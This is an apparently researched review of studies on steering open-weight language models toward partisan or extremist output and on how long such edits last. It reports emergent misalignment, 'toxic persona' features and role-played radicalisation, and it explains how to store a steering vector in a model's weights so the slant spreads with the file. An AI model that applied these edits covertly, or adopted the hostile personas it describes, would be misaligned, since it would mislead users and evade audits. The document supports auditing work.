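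*Steering Towards Fairness* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) instead added vectors to reduce slant in two seven-billion-parameter models. On social issues, a vector that combined several layers halved their measure of bias. On economic issues, the same method reduced bias by less than 5%, though a vector from a single layer reduced it by up to 30%. Applying the vectors more strongly gave worse results.

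However, the reduction in bias was measured by counting words. "Equality" and "justice" counted as progressive, "heritage" and "stability" as conservative, and "capitalism" as right-leaning, even in a text attacking it. A text with none of the listed words scored as perfectly neutral, so part of the reduction may reflect a change in vocabulary rather than position.

### Why did other pushes leave the model balanced?

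Tam's *The Neutral Mask* seems to contradict these results. It compares the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and most of its edits push along single features from a sparse autoencoder instead of the whole partisan direction. Of the five features, one represents attacks on the Biden administration, one represents progressive advocacy, and three represent styles of writing. Tam tested each feature and the full direction on 12 prompts at five strengths, producing 360 texts from each model.

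Steering along the anti-Biden feature made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke". The instruct model, given the same prompt and steering, described what the programmes are designed to do. Steering along the progressive feature made the base model call them a moral imperative, while the instruct model again described them, this time mentioning systemic barriers. Tam reports that the instruct model stayed balanced however it was steered.

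The evidence that these features control the base model is weaker than it first appears. Without any edit, the base model already called the diversity programmes "not only a good idea" and wrote that abortion access should be a right, so pushing it toward progressive advocacy on those two prompts changed its stance little. Of the political examples Tam prints, only the anti-Biden push clearly reversed the base model's stance.

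Tam proposes that training for neutrality cut the link between partisan features and the text but left the partisan direction in place. Across 84 prompts, the five features Tam identified as political were sometimes active in the base model and never in the instruct model. If so, a strong push along the whole direction could get around the training where a push along one feature could not. Consistent with this explanation, the anti-Biden feature moved the partisan score only about an eighth as far as the full direction did at the same nominal strength (1.46 against 12).

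Tam also notes that each push moved the partisan score by the same amount in both models, and takes this as a sign that the instruct model's representations still respond. But adding a fixed vector to any activation always changes its position along a fixed direction by the same amount. We therefore can't learn anything about either model from the equal shifts, and the only evidence for a broken link is the generated text.

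Prompt format may also explain part of the difference. In *The Neutral Mask*, the instruct model replies as an assistant, for example by neutrally summarizing arguments about abortion. In the earlier paper, nominally the same model continues the sentence as a web page might, and even produces a newspaper byline with a date and time. This suggests that the earlier prompts lacked the formatting that marks a conversation. Neutrality training mostly covers conversations, so it may have had little influence on those completions even before the edit.

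A direct test would push both versions along the full direction, using the same prompts in the same format, and compare the texts. Tam ran the full-direction push on both models in the second study, but the paper reports only the change in score, not the resulting text.

On any of these explanations, training for neutrality changes how the model behaves in ordinary use without removing what it has learned about partisanship. Balanced answers from a released model are therefore weak evidence that it will stay balanced if someone edits it. The training does offer some resistance, since it withstood the single-feature pushes. But someone who wants partisan text can avoid that training by using the base model, which wrote one-sided answers to many of Tam's prompts without any edit.

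### Refusals and unusable answers

An edited model may refuse to answer instead of changing sides. *When Models Refuse* (Kabir, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Google's Gemma 2 9B on political questions that each offered a liberal and a conservative answer. The steering vectors came from 874 of these questions, and the main tests used another 126. In an initial search for the best layer, steering could lower Gemma's probability of giving the liberal answer from nearly 100% to 45%, but Llama's only from 96% to 80%. Stronger steering toward conservative answers made Gemma give them more often, but mostly made Llama refuse.

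Kabir argues that Llama refuses because it lacks the concepts needed to reason as a conservative, not because its safety training forbids the answer. Using sparse autoencoders, Kabir found about seven times as many active features per statement in Gemma as in Llama. When Kabir removed 71 political features from Gemma, it too began to refuse on most topics. But removing that many features could disrupt a model in other ways, as Kabir partly acknowledges. Removing 71 unrelated features would be a useful comparison. Also, the autoencoder for Llama was trained on the base model, so it may have missed features specific to the instruct version.

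A stronger reason for doubt is that other studies got conservative answers from the same Llama model. Tam's edits produced them in free text, and Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) got them on the Political Compass test in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*. That team tested seven models in 14 languages but steered only Llama 3.1 8B, and only in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. In English, steering 256 attention heads moved the model toward the chosen side for all 11 wordings of the prompt, and steering toward conservative answers produced no unusable answers at any of the three reported strengths. The refusals Kabir found may therefore depend on the questions or on where the edit was made, rather than on a lack of conservative concepts.

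Gurgurov and colleagues used the difference between the average activations for liberal and conservative texts, the kind of vector that separated the parties poorly in Tam's data. Their result suggests that a direction can be a mediocre classifier and still steer well. Their vectors came only from English texts but also shifted answers in the other four languages, at a cost in quality that varied widely. These are the average numbers of refusals and irrelevant answers on the 62-question test, at the middle strength of 25:

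| Language | No edit | Pushed conservative | Pushed liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

The model failed to answer more than half of the test questions when it was steered in a liberal direction in Turkish, so its measured position there rests on a minority of them. In Romanian, steering in a conservative direction caused most of the failures. The researchers suggest that languages may vary because the model had more training data in some than in others, but this would not explain why the direction that causes more failures differs between languages.

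### Does the change carry over to other tasks?

An edit that slants essays may have a different effect on other political tasks. Zhang tested three such tasks with Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, all with seven or eight billion parameters. In the first, the models judged whether 240 short policy statements leaned liberal or conservative. Llama 2 called more of them conservative when pushed left and more of them liberal when pushed right, as though it were judging them relative to its own new position. With 32 edited heads, the correlation between the strength of the edit and the average label was -0.97 in Llama 2 and -0.99 in Qwen. Averaging over many statements tends to produce high correlations, so these are weak evidence of how an edit affects individual labels. In Llama 3.1, the correlation was -0.55 with 32 edited heads but 0.94 with 64, so someone steering that model could get the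 opposite of what they intended.

The second task was to rewrite statements neutrally. Strong steering to the left made the model insert phrases such as "systemic oppression" into the rewrites, while equally strong steering to the right soon made them incoherent.

The third asked the model to answer "as a liberal" or "as a conservative" and say whether it would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. As a liberal, every model chose Biden at every edit strength. As a conservative, Llama 3.1 and Qwen moved slightly toward Trump when pushed right, but Llama 2 moved toward Biden. Zhang suggests that the stated identity may override the edit, or that training to be agreeable may favour Biden. The unchanged liberal answers also do not show that a model's own lean stayed fixed, because a model with any political lean could correctly predict that a liberal would vote for Biden.

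Edits unrelated to politics can also shift political answers. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues steered models with vectors for emotions and gave them the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties. In Mistral 7B, positive emotions moved individual answers to the left and negative ones to the right. But the ranking of parties by how closely they matched the model stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions. The ranking depends on all the answers together, so a few changes may not alter it.

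The other two models hardly changed their answers. Qwen 2.5 7B gave a fixed answer to 89% of the questions and Gemma 2 9B to 95%. Yet Gemma 2 9B was the model that Kabir steered most easily, using a political vector. How easily a model can be steered therefore seems to depend on the vector and the test as much as on the model. Hollbeck and colleagues conclude that safety audits should measure positions on concrete policies separately from partisan identity. An audit of the party ranking alone would have missed the changes in Mistral.

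### Editing compared with prompting

A persona prompt often moves a model further than these edits do, with much less work. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* gave seven leading commercial models 70- to 250-word descriptions of 12 political characters and collected 63,700 answers to a questionnaire. The choice of character explained about 88% of the variation on economic questions and 93% on social ones. The choice of model explained less than 3%, and refusals stayed at 1.19% even when the prompt explicitly allowed them. The percentages for character are high partly because the researchers chose characters from across the political range, but a model that refused to play them would have produced a different result.

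Comparing these figures with the correlations for edited essays would be misleading because the models and tasks both differ. Kabir allows a closer comparison because it tested prompting and steering on the same two small models with the same questions. Gemma readily took on the conservative role when prompted and also responded well to steering. Llama often refused the role when prompted, particularly on divisive social issues, and still refused when steered.

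Steering also tends to reduce text quality more than prompting does. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) tested personality traits, not politics. In Llama 3.1 8B, a simple difference-of-averages vector scored 49.8 for expressing the desired trait when the text had to meet a fixed standard of coherence, but 30.2 when it had to be as coherent as prompted text. The study's best method, one of several trained to imitate the effect of a prompt, scored 76.5 under the stricter standard. Much of the gap between steering and prompting therefore comes from crude vectors. Better ones can close at least part of it, but they require training.

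A hidden system prompt is usually the simpler way for someone who runs a chatbot to make it favour one side. But an edit has adjustable strength, takes up none of the input, and can't be read by getting the model to reveal its instructions. Someone distributing a slanted model can also store the edit in its weights, whereas a prompt works only if the next person keeps using it.

### How easy is steering?

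Labelled data is not much of an obstacle. The political studies used the following material to make their vectors:

| Study | Material | Models edited |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 552 politicians' names and public voting scores | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B |
| Tam | 190,491 tweets labelled by party | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | 1,280 texts for each side | Llama 3.1 8B |
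| Kabir | 874 two-answer questions | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B |
| Nadeem and colleagues | Up to 30 pairs of opposed statements per category | DeepSeek 7B, Mistral 7B |

The largest of these sets is free to download. Other studies used much smaller sets. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) made vectors for 50 behaviours, using five positive and five negative prompts for each. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) used a single pair of contrasting prompts for each vector. A vector made from so few examples is more likely to pick up an accidental difference between them, such as tone or length.

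Computing power is a small obstacle for models of this size. Tam's full pipeline, including sparse autoencoders that steering does not need, took more than 50 hours on one high-end graphics processor, and developing it took more than 1,000 hours. Kim and colleagues' method needs only short prompts and small regressions, and their code is public.

Skill matters more, though a competent programmer can do the work. The main difficulty is choosing the layer, the number of heads and the strength, because a bad choice can have no effect, have the opposite effect or produce nonsense. Finding good settings means trying many combinations and checking the text each time. Settings that work in one model may fail in another, as they did for Zhang. None of these political edits involved a model with more than nine billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the methods work on much larger ones.

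The main practical drawback is lost quality, and how much that matters depends on the use. Someone who wants a few hundred partisan posts can generate thousands and discard those that are incoherent or argue for the wrong side. The operator of a public chatbot can't filter as easily, because users see every answer. An edit strong enough to change the chatbot's answers on most issues would also risk contradictions, refusals and fabricated quotations that could expose the slant.

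## Can a released model be given an extremist identity?

No published study appears to have edited a model's activations toward a named extremist ideology, such as neo-Nazism, jihadism or a violent far-left movement. Researchers' partisan edits have targeted mainstream positions on the left and right. The closest published target is conspiracy thinking, which *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) tried to induce in Gemma 2 9B. Its examples included claims about secret elites and a shadow government. Many extremist movements make such claims, but a person can believe them without joining one.

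The remaining evidence is indirect and covers several outcomes. A model may write in a hostile tone without favouring any doctrine, or endorse a doctrine in calm, academic prose. It may also be hostile and endorse a doctrine, but still be of little use to a movement because its text is inaccurate, incoherent or unconvincing.

Hostility alone does not meet the usual definitions of extremism. *Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026) adapts a definition from the researcher J.M. Berger, in which an extremist believes that their own group's success or survival always requires hostile action against another group. *XGUARD* (Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues, 2025) grades models' answers on a five-level scale, from refusal (0) through ambiguous content (1), sympathy for extremist views (2) and propaganda that justifies violence (3) to help with recruitment or attacks (4).

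### Hostile traits are easy to produce

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are steering vectors for character traits. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested them for 53 traits in two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Exaggerated and undesirable styles changed most. Hyperbole was among the five most steerable traits in both models, and rudeness was among the top five in Qwen3. Traits the models already showed, such as resourcefulness, barely changed.

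One of the traits was "evil", and OpenAI's model refused to write the examples needed to compute its vector. Zeng and colleagues instead took a vector from a modified version of the model. Steered with that vector, the original model scored an average of 61.6 out of 100 for evil. The standard deviation was 44, so most answers were near one end of the scale or the other. In some answers, the model's written reasoning began to turn harmful and then returned to a refusal. The scores are uncertain because the model graded its own answers, and the study did not compare the vector with random vectors of equal strength.

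An extremist identity would combine several traits, which may be harder to produce than a single trait. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3 toward every pair of 19 general traits. In 120 pairs, the model showed neither trait strongly without steering. When it was steered toward both, both traits remained strong in only 35 of those pairs, one suppressed the other in 45, and both weakened in 40. Adding separate vectors for anger and charisma, for example, may therefore produce neither.

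Hostile behaviour can also come from a single internal feature. Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful examples, such as insecure computer code, can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that such training strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm in four open-weight models. When they steered individual features in previously well-behaved models, up to 62% of answers were misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a similar "toxic persona" feature that activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters.

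These results describe something like a stock villain, who can threaten and deceive people without having a political programme or a particular group as an enemy. The results are therefore evidence about hostile tone and harmful conduct, not about doctrine.

### Does a vector supply the doctrine?

Members of an extremist movement share a history, heroes, enemies and a vocabulary. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), an earlier version of *What Can We Actually Steer?*, gives some reason to think that steering vectors convey such knowledge poorly. It compared steering with prompting in Llama 3.1 8B across 50 behaviours, using another model to score from 0 to 100 how well each answer showed the target behaviour.

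| Type of behaviour | Steered | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Social types, such as vegan advocates or pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering matched prompting for traits but did much worse for identities. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change the style of a model's output but cannot supply the substance of an identity. The model already had the knowledge, since it did well when prompted to be Curie, but the steering vector did not bring out enough of it.

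That conclusion may be too general. Bas and Novak steered a single layer and made each vector from only a few contrasting prompts. When they used more examples for the vegan persona, the model tolerated stronger steering. Tam's partisan edits also led a model to cite think tanks that suited the chosen side. A vector can therefore bring out some associated knowledge, even if the model also invents quotations.

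An extremist persona is probably more like the social types and public figures than a trait like extraversion. If so, based on these results, a steered model would adopt a movement's contempt and certainty more readily than its history and ideas. Its answers would also tend to stray from the question. Across all behaviours, steered answers scored 44 for relevance and 49 for coherence, while prompted answers scored about 80 and 88.

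However, prompting might have a smaller advantage for extremist roles, none of which Bas and Novak tested. Llama's safety training may lead it to refuse to play a neo-Nazi, while a harmless role such as a pirate should not trigger a refusal. Prompting would then produce fewer usable answers, and how well steering worked would depend on whether it also weakened the refusals.

### How much extremist text do models learn from?

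A vector can only bring out what a model has already learned. Nikolaev and Mattheis looked for extremist text in Dolma, the public collection of about three trillion English tokens used to train the OLMo models. They used language models to screen a random sample of 200,000 documents and a second model to check the ones flagged. From this, they conclude that Dolma probably contains hundreds of thousands of documents with extremist content and hate speech. Much of Dolma comes from web collections that other developers also use, so other models have probably seen many of the same pages.

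They call this a lower bound because no one rechecked the documents that the first models rejected. But when Mattheis, who studies extremist speech, read 30 of the flagged texts closely, she judged only ten to be extremist. Six were hate speech without an extremist narrative, and four were news reports. Depending on the definition of extremism, the second model confirmed between 150 and 176 of the texts flagged by the most cautious screening model, or about one document in 1,100 to 1,300. If only a third of those were extremist, the rate would be about one in 3,400 to 4,000. Thirty texts are too few to establish the rate, but even the lower figure would mean a large number of extremist documents in a collection of this size.

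Nine of the ten extremist texts were right-wing, including two that called for violence, and one was left-wing. None was jihadist, perhaps because online platforms remove jihadist material more strictly. Models trained on such data may reproduce some movements' own language better than others'. But they can also learn the movements' doctrines from histories, court reports and journalism.

A model that has read about a movement cannot necessarily write like a member. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of the coded language that extremists use among themselves, found that general-purpose models often misread it. Further training on related text does not reliably change a model's behaviour either. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on web documents about villains and domination did not reliably make them misaligned, although training on the same content in another form did.

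### Narrow fine-tuning and extreme views

Fine-tuning has come much closer to producing an extremist identity. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues reported that narrow fine-tuning gave a model the persona of a historical extremist. Because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, this result does not show that a steering vector could do the same.

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested whether milder political material can have extreme side effects. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a hosted OpenAI model, on answers about economics that leaned right or left but were factually defensible and passed content moderation. They then gave it two sets of 85 prompts that probed for hard-right and hard-left views. A language model scored the answers from 0 (no extreme content) to 1.

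| What the model was fine-tuned on | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| False claims about food safety | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Both economics models became more extreme in both political directions. The right-leaning model scored slightly higher on the hard-left prompts than on the hard-right ones. A model trained on pseudoscience with no political slant had the highest scores in the table. Many of the prompts pushed for extreme answers, so some of the increase probably came from the models becoming less resistant to leading questions rather than adopting a doctrine.

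Eight neutral questions, which asked what the model thought of a social group, give better evidence. The original model never gave an extreme answer to these. The right-leaning economics model did so 28% of the time, and a model trained on musical tastes associated with American conservatives did so 51% of the time. The pseudoscience model reached 69%, so even on neutral questions, extreme answers did not require political training.

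The examples from each side also differ in how much they reveal. When asked about the work of the political scientist Charles Murray, one right-leaning model attributed most of the gap between Black and white Americans' IQ scores to genes. The left-leaning economics model, asked for the strongest case for violent revolution, argued that real redistribution usually requires violence or the threat of it. Because the question requested that case, the answer is weak evidence of what the model would argue without being asked to.

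The effect was smaller in Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model, than in GPT-4.1. Across topics outside economics, right-leaning training moved Gemma by 0.04 on the researchers' ideology scale and GPT-4.1 by 0.19. Left-leaning training moved Gemma by 0.09 and GPT-4.1 by 0.17. These figures measure the average political shift, not extremism. Adding an equal amount of ordinary assistant answers to GPT-4.1's training data roughly halved its leftward shift and removed most of its rightward shift.

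Emergent misalignment also appears inconsistently in open-weight models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempted replication that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 such models, mostly the largest. Ideological side effects may also be inconsistent, but no one has tested them across a comparable range of models.

When training on one topic changes a model's behaviour on others, the change may be partly predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five open-weight models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one topic and tested them on others. For example, how often a model gave unsafe medical advice largely predicted how often it gave unsafe advice about home repairs. The relationship was similar enough across models that the researchers could partly predict the behaviour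 of a model they had left out of the calculation. These predictions typically explained about two-thirds of the variation in unsafe advice, and they worked better for sycophancy. The study did not include political views, but if extremist views spread in the same way, tests on a few topics could help estimate the risk on others.

Researchers disagree about whether any of this amounts to a new identity. Graham and colleagues think their models partly inferred a persona from the training answers and applied it elsewhere. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from a change of persona. They found that the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful when the question was closer to the training data in the original model's activations. They also found no general misalignment direction that transferred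 between fine-tuned models.

A model's description of itself is also an unreliable guide to its behavior. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful material. Some of the resulting models that gave harmful answers described themselves as misaligned, while others identified as aligned AI systems. A model could likewise produce extremist text while describing itself as moderate.

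### Can AI agents radicalise one another?

A conversation can also push a model's answers toward extremes, without changes to its weights or activations. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct talk for 30 turns. One played a person based on a respondent to the 2024 General Social Survey, a large US survey, and the other had instructions to make that person's beliefs more extreme. The team repeated this with 3,309 personas and compared the results with neutral conversations about the same beliefs.

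The target rated its belief as more important after these conversations than after neutral ones. It also became more hostile to opponents and offered more money and time to the cause. Its stated willingness to go to war rose too. Its support for violent protest first fell, then ended slightly higher than after a neutral conversation. The effects were stronger when the influencer built on a belief that already mattered to the persona. Related beliefs also shifted, but an unrelated one stayed fairly stable, which makes a general drift toward high ratings a less likely explanation.

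The target models were playing a role throughout, and most of the example beliefs were everyday ones, such as that retirement improves quality of life. A model that offers to fight for that belief may only be continuing an increasingly heated scene. The study shows that a role-played character can escalate under pressure, but not that the model adopted an extremist doctrine or would keep one in a new conversation.

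### What do unedited models already produce?

An edit matters less if a released model already produces extremist content on request. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that combats antisemitism, tested 17 open-weight models for this and published the results in December 2025 as *The Safety Divide*. It gave each model ten requests, ten times each, collecting 1,700 answers. The requests covered antisemitic claims, Holocaust denial, weapons and information that could help someone plan an attack.

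ADL combined refusals, evasions and harmful content into a score out of 100. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 84 and Google's Gemma 3 scored 57. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 99, partly because it refused almost everything, and ADL left it out of most results. Two hosted OpenAI models, tested for comparison, scored 94 (GPT-4o) and 75 (GPT-5), so the hosted models did not always do better than the open-weight ones.

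The request for Holocaust-denial material produced harmful content in about 24 of 170 answers (14%). No model refused a request about an antisemitic conspiracy theory. These figures are rough because ADL detected harmful content largely by searching for words such as "racist" and "kill". This method could flag an answer that condemned racism and miss a polite denial of the Holocaust. ADL reviewed some answers by hand but acknowledges that errors may remain.

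The test shows how unedited models respond to hostile requests. It involved no steering or fine-tuning, so it cannot show whether an edit would raise the 14% figure. It also cannot show that a model holds a view, because supplying denial material on request shows compliance, not belief. People can also remove much of an open-weight model's refusal training, which makes the model more compliant but does not in itself give it an ideology.

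Ten attempts per request may also miss rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 313 harmful requests of many kinds. The model answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when each was tried once, but 74% at least once when each was tried 10,000 times. Someone running a model on their own computer can make that many attempts without a provider noticing.

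Models also differ greatly in how readily they produce extremist text. Abishethvarman and colleagues tested models with 3,840 prompts about propaganda, recruitment and attacks. Gemma 2 produced extremist content in response to 97% of them and Llama 3 to 3%. Llama 3 was also used to detect such content, so its own low score needs an independent check. Fine-tuning meant to make Llama 2 safer raised its rate from 58% to 95%. Answers from Gemma and DeepSeek were mostly rated as sympathy or propaganda rather than practical help.

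Even an answer that offers practical help may be useless. When ADL asked for locations that an attacker might want, Gemma 3 supplied them with little caution, but nearly all the addresses were wrong. Propaganda needs less factual accuracy, but it still has to sound authentic to its audience. None of these studies had experts on a particular movement judge whether a model's text could pass as the movement's own.

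## How long do the edits last?

A runtime edit lasts only as long as the software applies it, and even then its effect can fade or reverse as a conversation goes on. A weight edit is saved in the model file, so anyone who downloads the file gets the edit too, but it may not last if they retrain the model, compress it or merge it with another.

### Within one conversation

Steering can keep its full effect throughout a single long answer. *VERS* (2026) steered reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, away from expressing doubt. Adding a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer removed 99–100% of detected doubt at every position up to the 50th paragraph. Random vectors of the same length, added at the same places, did not do this, so the effect depended on the vector's direction.

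Edits are harder to sustain in conversations, because each reply becomes part of the input for the next one. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 8B over 20 turns and scored replies jointly on fluency and expression of the target concept. The best steering vector, which excludes variation shared with other concepts, such as topic or style, sustained a joint score of 80% and eventually matched a system prompt. Other steering methods drifted, including one that uses the plain difference between average activations. Gurgurov and colleagues used that method for their political edits, so those edits may fade faster than tests on single answers suggest.

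*DIAL* (2026) did find that steering lasted longer than prompting. In a conversation of ten unrelated requests, an instruction given only in the first turn had almost no effect by the tenth. A trained steering method that acted on every token also weakened, scoring 0.75 by the tenth turn on a scale that runs to 2. When the training included longer conversations, the score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout. Much of the fading may therefore occur because people usually make the vectors from single answers.

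A model can also recover while an edit is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them toward an unrelated topic. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was asked how to calculate a probability and began describing standing, sitting and lying positions. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sound explanation, with a stray reference to a law of optics.

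Such recoveries were rare. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and the new attempt was better about half the time, for a recovery rate of 3.8%. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, recovered in under 1% of answers. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. The researchers counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed a model that drifted back to the subject without comment.

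This kind of recovery may not carry over to political steering, because it seems to depend on visibly off-topic text. McKenzie and colleagues had the same model continue the openings of steered answers without steering. It restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model in a matched comparison, so reading the off-topic text was enough to trigger a restart. A partisan answer to a question about the minimum wage is still on topic, so it lacks that cue.

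Telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it went off-topic raised its recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. A user might get a similar effect by asking a slanted chatbot to check its answers for bias, but the study tested only irrelevant topics.

Steering that is relevant to the conversation has lasted longer in the same model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to tell Llama 3.3 70B to be dishonest or dismissive, and steered it toward honesty or compassion. All three steering methods restored honesty over five turns and compassion over ten. One method, which added the same vector to every token, made the text more repetitive and, in the compassion test, less coherent over time. The other two changed only tokens whose activations fell on the wrong side of a threshold,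 and caused less repetition.

These results show that at least some steering works on Llama 3.3 70B. But the model's original training already favoured honesty and compassion, so the steering went in the same direction. Partisan steering would work against training for neutrality and might be less durable.

### Directions that change during a conversation

A fixed vector can also have a different effect later in a conversation because the model's representations have changed. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to yes/no questions. They replayed a scripted conversation in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Afterwards, false answers about chakras lay further toward the "true"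 end than correct ones did. Answers about basic science mostly kept their positions.

The changes seem to follow the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the positions flipped back and forth as the model took each side. Clearly fictional stories had much less effect.

An edit can work in one long conversation and have the opposite effect in another. Lampinen and colleagues also tested steering, using a direction that made the model more likely to answer yes when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it more likely to answer no, but after a conversation about consciousness, it had roughly its usual effect.

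The study examined only a few conversations and covered truth and ethics, not ideology. But Kozlowski and colleagues found that the associations of the liberal–conservative axis change with the political role a model plays, so the effect of a partisan vector could change too. For example, if a user got a right-steered chatbot to argue as a progressive, the steering might weaken or reverse. Model size may also matter. The representations changed somewhat less in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 than in the 27-billion one, and hardly at all in the 4-billion one. Political edits tested only on small models could therefore prove less stable in large ones.

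### From the software to the file

A runtime edit doesn't change the weight file, so it ends as soon as the software stops adding the vector. Anyone who receives only the file gets the original model, so a person who wants to pass on the slant must also share the vector and software that applies it.

Even within the computation of a single token, a steering vector's effect depends on the vector staying in place until late in the network. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added vectors at one layer of a Qwen and a Llama model and subtracted them at a later one. In all 14 cases, which involved simple word tasks, the subtraction removed the effect unless it came late in the network. Much of the effect first survived when the subtraction came at layers 22–24 in Qwen and 18–25 in Llama.

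After someone switches off an edit, the text already in the conversation remains. In the test by McKenzie and colleagues, the unsteered model explicitly rejected an off-topic opening in at most 13.5% of cases. Slanted replies could likewise influence later ones in the same conversation, but a new conversation starts without them. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) describes a way to carry a change into later sessions, though the method also depends on software to store the change and add it back when a new conversation resembles the old one.

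Storing the edit in the file removes that dependence. For a constant vector, this takes only a line of algebra, which Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, set out. Many calculations in a model multiply an input z by a matrix of weights W and add a fixed list of numbers b, called a bias. If the software then adds a steering vector αv, the result is:

Wz + b + αv = Wz + (b + αv)

Replacing b with b + αv therefore gives exactly the same output without special software. If b is (0.1, 0.2) and αv is (1, 0), the new bias is (1.1, 0.2). Some models, including Llama 3.1, have no bias at the relevant points, so someone would have to add one equal to αv.

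A bias is equivalent to steering only if the steering vector is the same for every token. A bias also acts on the user's prompt, whereas software can restrict steering to the reply. A bias also cannot reproduce methods that scale the steering strength to each activation, as Xenos and colleagues did, or that skip some tokens, as Herbster and colleagues did.

Ablation can go into the weight matrices themselves. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, give the standard formula for a direction d of length 1:

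W′ = W − a·ddᵀW

The term ddᵀW is the part of the matrix that writes along d. Setting a to 1 removes all of it, and a smaller value removes some. Applying the edit with a set to 1 to every matrix that writes to the residual stream stops the model from writing along d. Changing the minus to a plus strengthens the direction, but only where the model already writes along it. Glass and colleagues say that a constant vector "cannot be absorbed into weights", which is true of these matrices, but a bias can absorb one.

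### Turning a vector into small weight changes

A bias pushes every token in the same way, whether or not the text has anything to do with the target trait. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, instead use the steering vector to find the parts of a model that already contribute to a trait, and adjust those. The parts are individual attention heads and neurons. When a part receives an input x, the edit changes its output by

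λ(k·x)v

where v is the steering vector, scaled to length 1. The formula answers three questions:

- **What changes?** The output moves only along v, which limits side effects on other concepts.
- **When does it change?** The vector k describes the inputs that already make this part write along v. The product k·x is large for those inputs and small for others.
- **How much does it change?** The number λ depends on how closely the part's average output lines up with v. The method strengthens parts that write along v, weakens those that write against it, and leaves those with little connection to it alone.

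Sun and colleagues derive all three quantities from formulas, so the method needs no training. It does need example answers and a small search for good settings. They compared it with three runtime steering methods on three traits:

| Trait | Models | Gain over the best runtime method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests despite attempts to get around refusals | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B | 17.2% |
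| Preferring true answers | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3 8B | 9.8% |
| Shorter reasoning | Qwen3 4B, OpenMath-Nemotron 7B | 12.2% |

The gains are averages, measured at equal performance on unrelated tasks such as mathematics and programming. In some models, the edits had to be selective. When the method edited every part of Llama 3 8B for truthfulness, the model's accuracy on the unrelated tasks fell from 63% to zero.

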